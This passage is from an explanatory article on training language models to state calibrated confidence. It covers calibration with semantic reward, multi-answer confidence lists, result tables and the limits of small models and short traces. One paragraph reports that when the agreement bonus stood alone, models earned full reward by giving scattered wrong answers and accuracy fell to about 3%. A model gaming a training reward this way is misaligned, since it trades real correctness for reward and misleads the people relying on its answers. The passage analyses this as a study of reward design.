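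Giving correctness more weight might help. The proof holds for any weight *λ* of at least 1, and with *λ* = 2 the advantage of a right answer at 30% confidence would rise from 0.60 to 1.60. However, this would weaken the relative incentive for accurate confidence.

### Rewarding agreement instead of a number

RLCR and DCPO both depend on the confidence number the model writes, which can vary between responses that give the same answer. Yu and colleagues' method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR), drops the number and trains the model so that agreement among its answers becomes informative about whether they are correct.

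During training, the model answers each question eight times. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus proportional to the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A wrong answer gets only a bonus proportional to the share that disagree with it, so repeated wrong answers get less than scattered ones. At test time, the model answers 16 times, and its confidence comes from the semantic entropy of those answers.

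| Model | ECE: untrained / binary / CSR | AUROC: untrained / binary / CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.173 / 0.186 / 0.108 | 0.747 / 0.767 / 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.111 | 0.788 / 0.782 / 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.201 / 0.206 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.748 / 0.805 |

The figures are averages over HotpotQA, which the models trained on, and three other datasets. On average, accuracy stayed within 2 points of that from binary-reward training. The gains also persisted with four other ways of calculating confidence from the 16 answers, which is good evidence that the answers themselves had changed.

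The agreement bonus can't replace the reward for correctness. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, since a model can earn the full bonus by giving eight different wrong answers. Even the combined reward can favor wrong answers, because the weight on the bonus rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. If one attempt in eight is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, then at the final weight the right attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1.2. This might explain part of the 1 to 4 points of accuracy that CSR lost on HotpotQA compared with the binary reward.

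Yu and colleagues also report that RLCR lowered ECE but worsened discrimination compared with the untrained models. However, they measured the untrained models' confidence by semantic entropy over 16 samples and the RLCR models' confidence by the number stated in a single response. The comparison shows that sampling can rank answers better than RLCR's stated numbers, but not that RLCR made the models' stated confidence less informative.

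However, sampling takes a lot of compute. Clustering 16 answers to a question takes 120 pairwise judgments by another model, although a simple measure of word overlap gave almost the same ECE. The models also answered briefly, so the tests don't show how the method would work with long reasoning traces.

### Training a model to give several answers

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B to list three answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, for example, the model might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

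The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average squared error of the three confidences:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}R_i-\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(q_i-R_i)^2 .$$

Since the first sum isn't divided by three, correctness weighs three times as much relative to confidence as it does in RLCR. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, with that confidence stated honestly, contributes 0.23 instead of 0.09, so the model has a much stronger incentive to look for better answers when it is unsure.

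On a dataset of medical diagnoses, the three answers included 0.77 correct ones on average and used 510 tokens, compared with 0.65 and 1,378 when a single-answer RLCR model answered three times. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the list included more correct answers (0.27 versus 0.22), and its first answer was right more often (19% versus 17%). Puri and colleagues also report that the set is better calibrated as a whole, meaning that its total confidence better matches the chance that it contains a right answer.

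Lists could also make a model less likely to state high confidence in contradictory answers. When a question has only one right answer, the training penalises lists whose confidences add up to more than 100%, so the model has to divide its confidence among the candidates.

### Small models and short traces

All four studies trained open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *CALIBER* also included a 30-billion-parameter model, but that is still far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Developers of closed models may already use calibration rewards, but these experiments can't show how well such rewards work at DeepSeek-R1's scale.

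The traces were also short. Damani and colleagues allowed at most 1,536 tokens on HotpotQA and 4,096 on mathematics, and Ma and colleagues' models averaged about 1,300 tokens with thinking switched off. A longer trace gives a model more chances to find its own mistakes, which could make calibration rewards work better. But it also puts thousands of tokens between the first signs of doubt and the confidence statement, and a reward given only at the end may teach the model little about which tokens mattered.
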